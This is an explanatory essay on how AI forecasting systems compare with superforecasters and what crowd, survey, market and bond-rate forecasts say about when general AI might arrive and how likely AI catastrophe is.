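In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines news searches with an ensemble of models, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

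A test for a difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is not evidence of a difference but doesn't show that they are equal either. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that many of the margins of error overlapped and that its superforecasts dated from 2024. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the latest models and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty.

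Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and with little chance to update, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally forecast. It also complained that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were really database questions.

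Good Judgment's objection about copying bears more directly on information. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) ranked GPT-4.5 as the best model on ForecastBench, but GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market. According to its explanation of one forecast, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat the market in September 2025, when they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. That is a gain of only about 0.1 bits on a single decision.

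Comparing index scores from different dates can be misleading. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported an index score of 80.3 on market questions for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, though they had made no new forecasts. Their lead over the market's Brier score hadn't changed, but the average question in the benchmark had become harder, which lowered everyone's index.

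The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published any results by early December. The newest comparison comes from Metaculus, where AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI systems scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the ten best, scoring 12 points below the professionals.

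These results support the view that the best AI ensembles now match strong human forecasters on questions like these. They don't show whether a team of people and AI systems would beat either group alone.

### Does mixing in AI forecasts improve the price?

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 4,974 resolved questions. Each had an outside forecast, usually from a market or a human crowd and sometimes from a statistical model. Four open models from OpenAI and Meta forecast the same questions without seeing the outside forecast or searching the news. With one model, the mixture is:

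mixed forecast = outside forecast + λ × (model's forecast − outside forecast)

The best λ, the weight on the model's forecast, depends on whether the outside forecast tends to be wrong in the direction of the model's forecast. Suppose the market's forecast is 70% and the model's is 55%. If events with that pair of forecasts have happened 67% of the time, the best λ is 0.2, which gives a mixed forecast of 67%. If they have happened 70% of the time, the best λ is zero, even though the model disagrees by 15 points.

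Tiwari and colleagues ran this test with four models. After they corrected the outside forecast's calibration, the best single model's Brier score was 25% worse than the outside forecast's. But a mixture of all four models and the outside forecast did 3.4% better than the outside forecast alone. They set the mixture's weights using only questions that had already resolved.

The gain was largest where the crowd was weakest. It was about 7% on the crowd platform INFER and 5% on Manifold, but only 0.6% on Polymarket, where the true gain could easily be zero. The models received a combined weight of 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most.

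Showing the models the outside forecast roughly halved what they could add to it. As on Estimize, a forecaster who hasn't seen the crowd's forecast is more useful for averaging. To improve a price with AI forecasts, it is therefore better to hide the price from the models and combine it with their forecasts afterwards.

The result needs confirming on new events. On 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size, but its margin of error included zero. The models made all their forecasts after the events. Their training data ended at least 31 days before the forecast date, but some information about the outcomes may still have leaked in. The models were also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which might add more information, or less if they agree more closely with the market.

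If people consult the same models before they trade or forecast, combining the models' forecasts with theirs would add less information. Spiro looked for this influence on 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but both were also moving towards the truth. After Spiro allowed for that, the models' influence was small and not statistically significant. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so some influence remains possible.

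### Do models gain by deliberating?

Models can also read each other's forecasts and reasoning, then revise their own. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each group consisted of either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of one of them. Members received either the same background information or different pieces of it. The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the log score without its minus sign, so lower is better.

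| Group | Before deliberation | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, separate information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| One model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| One model, separate information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models gained about 4%, while groups of copies of one model gained nothing. The only significant result would narrowly miss the p-value threshold of 0.0125 set by the usual correction for running four tests.

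Pooled evidence can't explain the gain either, because the background information didn't make even the first forecasts significantly more accurate. Deliberation probably helped by exposing poor reasoning. Schneider and Schramm compared each group with its own earlier forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the groups would have improved on the Metaculus crowd.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes a procedure meant to let models share evidence without copying each other. Each model receives partly different documents and must cite the ones it uses. In the second round, each model sees the others' arguments and citations but not their probabilities, and can read any cited document. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that giving models separate evidence avoids herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them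 all the same evidence.

Dividing public documents among the models gives each one information the others lack and helps the group cover more evidence, but one model with enough time could read them all. The group's forecast can improve on a market price only if traders haven't already taken that evidence into account.

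## What information do crowd forecasts of AI's long-range future contain?

The best AI forecasting systems now match skilled people on questions that resolve within months. Questions about when AI will do nearly all human work, or whether it will cause a catastrophe, may stay open for decades, and the best-known answers come from crowds of people.

Metaculus asks when someone will publicly announce the first general AI system. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must pass a very hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a complicated model car. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys scientists who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in October 2023.

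In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now also surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP. LEAP defines general AI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

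| Forecasters | Made in | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | Someone announces a general AI system | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | One AI system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 2060 |
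| Tournament experts | October 2022 | The same | 2046 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that general AI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The LEAP dates assume that the event will happen this century, which makes them earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

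Forecasts of harm vary as much. The Metaculus crowd gives a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after general AI arrives. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked LEAP about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%.

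### How have forecasts about AI scored so far?

Critics have said that Metaculus' forecasts about AI are near chance. Metaculus staff replied with an analysis of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions. The community's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. A version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100% scored 0.182. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

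The simulation shows that the forecasts could be calibrated, but a crowd that knew only base rates would be calibrated too. About 37% of a similar set of Metaculus' AI questions resolved "yes", so forecasting 37% on every question would have scored about 0.232. The median forecast improves on that score by about 11%, and the weighted version by about 22%. Confirming an improvement as small as the median's would take roughly 270 questions.

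Metaculus also scored 88 questions about quantities and dates. On a scale where lower is better, the community scored 0.096, and a forecast that gave every value in the allowed range equal probability scored 0.172. The equal-probability forecast is easy to beat because the range usually includes values that nobody expects.

Few of these questions test long-range forecasting. In March 2023, Metaculus' track record included only eight yes-or-no questions with a forecast made five years before the answer, and none was about AI. Thirteen AI questions had a forecast made a year before the answer. On those, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and the weighted version of the forecast scored 0.107. Luck could explain much of the difference between the two forecasts.

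The 2022 tournament has a better record, because its participants forecast a fixed list of questions before the recent progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the 172 questions that have resolved. Three concerned AI models' scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY). Another concerned when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

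| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one event than to four independent ones. If they were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. The experts may also have been optimistic rather than well informed. Experts on climate technology expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, and were further from the truth. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

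Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

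The institute also checked whether people with better short-range records had different views on long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so a reader can't use these 38 questions to decide whether to trust people who fear AI or people who don't.

More recent short-range forecasts have also been too slow. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* found that by the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model had beaten the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts forecast how long a software task the best model would be able to complete 80% of the time at the end of the year. The testing organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

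Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now. Todd's comparison is informal, and he chose the measures after seeing most of the results. Murphy and colleagues note that LEAP's forecasts fall far short of the company leaders' warnings. Those leaders have private information because they see unreleased models, but they also gain from exciting investors, so their forecasts need the same scoring as everyone else's.

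### What did crowds say before the mathematical results of 2026?

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2023 AI Impacts survey forecast that a problem of this kind would be solved in 27 years, in about 2050. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, with a median answer of about 2054. Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

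Researchers whose median date was 2054 may still have thought a solution possible in 2026. If they assumed that a still-unsolved problem had the same chance of being solved each year, they gave about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. LEAP's experts, surveyed in August and September 2025, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. On the same assumption, that is about 6% for the first year. Todd, forecasting as a LEAP panelist, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

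When a single event happens after forecasters gave it a 4% or 6% chance, that could be bad luck. But the surveys' median date moved four years later between 2023 and 2024, while models were improving quickly, and the FrontierMath forecasts also underestimated progress. Todd's forecast of a 32% score at the end of 2026 was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but the best model reached 94% by September. Averaging more forecasts can't correct an error that nearly all the forecasters share.

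### Two ways of asking the same question

The AI Impacts surveys tested whether the wording of a question changes researchers' forecasts. Half the researchers received a set of years and estimated how likely AI was to reach a milestone by each one. The others received a set of probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. A person with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way. The median forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 34 years away among researchers who received years and 17 among those who received probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. The surveyors assigned the wording at random, so the 17-year gap can't come from differences in what the two groups knew.

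The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger, with a median date of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. Researchers who considered occupations first had to forecast four particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think of obstacles. The question about tasks, unlike the one about occupations, also told people to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

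The statistical method also matters. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends that people who want a simple summary give a range, saying that researchers think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

The tournament's forecasts also shifted with the definition. Hadshar, who wrote up its results on AI with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that general AI exists. In a survey soon afterwards, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of general AI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. The second definition is stricter, so the answers don't necessarily contradict each other, but a headline about "general AI" could use either number.

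LEAP avoids some arguments about definitions by asking what the panel will say in future, but this creates a new way to misread the results. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of panelists would choose each as best matching reality. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reported the result as 23% odds of rapid progress, but the average expert had said that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid". Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose it and still think rapid progress impossible. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its own report after critics pointed this out. Another critic, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, complained that even the "slow" scenario described something close to general AI, which left sceptics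 with no option that matched their view.

### How have the dates moved?

Hadshar quotes a tournament team that saw Metaculus' date for general AI move from about 2057 to 2042 within months in 2022. The team attributed the change to new models such as the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion and the language model LaMDA. By the end of October 2022, the date was 2040. In February 2025 it was April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Longterm Wiki's copy from February 2026 gives April 2033, and by mid-2026 the date was November 2030.

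A correct median date can move later because nothing has happened yet, but normally by about a year for each quiet year. The crowd's median moved three years later between February 2025 and February 2026, even though that period included the olympiad gold medal, and then moved more than two years earlier within a few months. This looks like noise or overreaction, though the history of one forecast can't prove it. Across 199 Metaculus questions about AI up to March 2023, forecasts moved about 50% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, but the excess could be due to chance.

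Between February 2025 and mid-2026, the crowd became more confident that general AI would come neither immediately nor very late. The date by which it gave a 25% chance of arrival moved from October 2026 to March 2028, while the date by which it gave a 75% chance moved from April 2038 to October 2036. The median alone doesn't show this change.

The AI Impacts forecast for when AI will be able to do all tasks barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then fell to 2047 within a year, during which ChatGPT came out. But the dates for 32 individual tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The researchers seem to have changed their general view of AI much more than their view of when it would do particular tasks.

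Crowd forecasts sometimes move because many people read the same report. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who had disagreed about when AI could replace a company's best research team, all moved their estimates to 2027 after the report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other people who revised their dates in response. If each of them is right to move, a crowd's date should move too, but their agreement is still one piece of evidence because they were all responding to the same report. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

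### Why didn't the tournament's groups agree?

The tournament's superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI, even after spending months reading each other's arguments. If they had disagreed because each group had evidence the other lacked, sharing it should have brought them closer. The remaining gap probably came from different starting assumptions.

The teams' written summaries support this. Hadshar quotes one team that said people differed mainly because some projected from the last year or two of progress, while others took a long view and noted that AI had existed for about 75 years and that optimists had repeatedly been wrong. Other people disagreed about whether larger versions of existing models would be enough or whether general AI needed a new idea. Everyone knew the same history, and nobody had private information that would have settled the argument.

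LEAP shows a similar pattern. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. In Zarnowitz and Lambros' survey of economists, disagreement made up only about a sixth of the equivalent total for inflation a few months ahead. Extremising LEAP's median would therefore be hard to justify, as it was with economists' long-range forecasts. Some of the disagreement is also noise. Panelists scored AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The average score rose, but 11% of participants lowered theirs by more than a point and 15% raised theirs by more than a point.

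The crowds are also less independent than they look in a table of forecasts. Teams in the tournament cited Metaculus' date, the AI Impacts survey and a well-known report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra as reasons for their own forecasts, and one team thought it might be wise to defer to them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) brings together surveys, markets and models of computing power, and reports that the markets and models now centre on the 2030s. People who make one kind of forecast usually know the others, so agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

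### Are these forecasts any better than a coin flip?

Some sceptics argue that forecast dates for general AI are no more informative than a coin flip between two periods. New technologies have no base rate, and AI forecasters in the late 2010s were too optimistic about self-driving cars and too pessimistic about image generation.

Even a vague forecast can beat a naive one. Metaculus's question on when general AI will arrive stays open until the end of 2199. A forecaster with no idea might spread the probability evenly over that time, giving each year about 0.6%. The crowd puts half its probability between March 2028 and October 2036, or about 6% a year. If general AI arrives in that period, the crowd's forecast will score more than three bits better than the even spread on a logarithmic scoring rule.

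An even spread over 173 years is a poor reference, though, because hardly anyone believes it. A constant yearly risk is a more demanding one. A risk of about 15% a year, starting in mid-2026, gives the crowd's median of November 2030. It also gives a 25% chance by April 2028 and a 75% chance by March 2035, close to the crowd's own dates of March 2028 and October 2036. The crowd's detailed curve therefore contains little more information than a constant risk of about 15% a year. Whether that figure is informative depends on where it came from, and no outcome has tested it.

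Another reply is that some people did foresee fast progress. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, has said that in internal discussions there he gave at least a 25% chance that larger language models would work as well as GPT-3 did. He has also said that in 2013 he extrapolated a trend and expected computers to beat the best Go players within a few years. He didn't present these as predictions that should convince others, since he hadn't published them in advance. Todd gives examples that people can check. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted the mathematical progress in July 2025, and the critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". AI 2027, a scenario published by Lifland and colleagues' group, forecast very fast progress, and events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it forecast.

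These successes show that the pace of AI was partly foreseeable, but not that the crowd foresaw it. Among thousands of forecasters, some will be right by luck, so the better test is whether the people who were right about 2025 and 2026 are also right about later years.

### Betting on extinction

Betting real money is a poor way to separate serious forecasts of AI's long-range future from casual ones, because the money is tied up for so long. Even a contract on general AI by the end of 2030 ties it up for four years. If traders want a 5% annual return and the exchange pays no interest, the price can sit anywhere in an 18-cent range without anyone earning that return by correcting it and holding to the end.

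If a contract pays $1 when humanity goes extinct, the buyer of "yes" can never collect, and the buyer of "no" wins whenever anyone is alive to be paid. Holding "yes" to the end is therefore worth nothing, whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 50%. Someone might still buy it to resell at a higher price, but that is a bet on other traders. If the price stays above zero, the most likely reason is that nobody wants to tie up money in "no" for decades.

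Metaculus points have the same weakness. Nobody will award them to a forecaster who was right about extinction, so anyone who cares only about their score should give the lowest probability allowed. The site's 1% forecast may reflect sincere answers, but a reader can't tell how many of the 168 forecasters behind it were thinking of their score.

Two people can get around this if the pessimist receives the money first. Suppose a sceptic pays a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist must pay back $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. Without interest, the pessimist expects to gain only if the chance of extinction is above 50%. But if the pessimist could earn 5% a year on the money, $123 today would cover the repayment, so the bet is worth taking if the chance of extinction is above 19%. The bet is a loan, so its terms depend as much on interest rates and the borrower's reliability as on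 beliefs about extinction.

### What do interest rates say?

Bond prices may hold information about the distant future because investors trade trillions of dollars of bonds that repay in 10, 20 or 30 years. If people expect AI to make them much richer soon, they have less reason to save. The same is true if they expect it to kill them. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return. A standard formula is:

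real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth in spending

The real interest rate is the interest rate after subtracting inflation, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% a year adds three percentage points to the real interest rate.

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real rates were too low for investors to be expecting either extinction or explosive growth within the next few decades. Their argument works best against near-certainty. A bond still pays in full if the transformation doesn't come. If investors think there is a probability p that it will come and make the repayment worthless, the price falls by at most that share, and the yearly rate rises by at most:

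−ln(1 − p) / years until repayment

If investors saw a 20% chance that general AI would make money worthless within 30 years, the interest rate on a 30-year bond would rise by at most 0.7 percentage points. Government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations can easily move rates by that much, so nobody could pick out the effect of AI. Metaculus gives a 75% chance of general AI by October 2036, which puts the limit for a 10-year bond at about 14 points. Rates have risen far less than that, so investors can't both share Metaculus' dates and think that general AI would make money worthless. They may think it will come later, or that its effects will be milder. Metaculus' own crowd expects the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year five years after general AI, which would raise rates by much less than 14 points.

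In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors lowered their forecasts of growth or the probability they gave to extreme outcomes. That would be a surprising response to impressive new models, and the sample of releases was small.

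Expectations about AI could also lower interest rates, because people who think AI will replace their work might save more, expecting to live on what they own. Even an investor who is sure that rates are too low has trouble profiting from it. Betting against long-term bonds can lose money for years before other investors agree, and the profit would arrive when the investor no longer needs it or is no longer alive. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument suggests that few investors will pay to study a question when profiting from the answer is this hard, so bond prices may reflect little research on AI.

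### What can readers use these forecasts for?

Short-range forecasts of test scores, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can do are the most useful, because we know how accurate past ones were. They have recently been too low. A reader can compare each new forecast with a simple continuation of the trend, since the tournament's median was no more accurate than that. Correcting new forecasts for last year's error is riskier because progress could slow down, though Todd reports that his own forecasts became more accurate after he adjusted for his mistakes at the end of 2025.

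The long-range surveys are good evidence of what informed people think. They show that many researchers see a serious chance of both very good and very bad outcomes, and that experts who have read each other's arguments still differ by decades. For this purpose, the full spread of answers is more useful than the median, which depends heavily on how the question is worded.

No outcome has yet tested the forecast dates for general AI or the forecast probabilities of catastrophe. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that general AI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.
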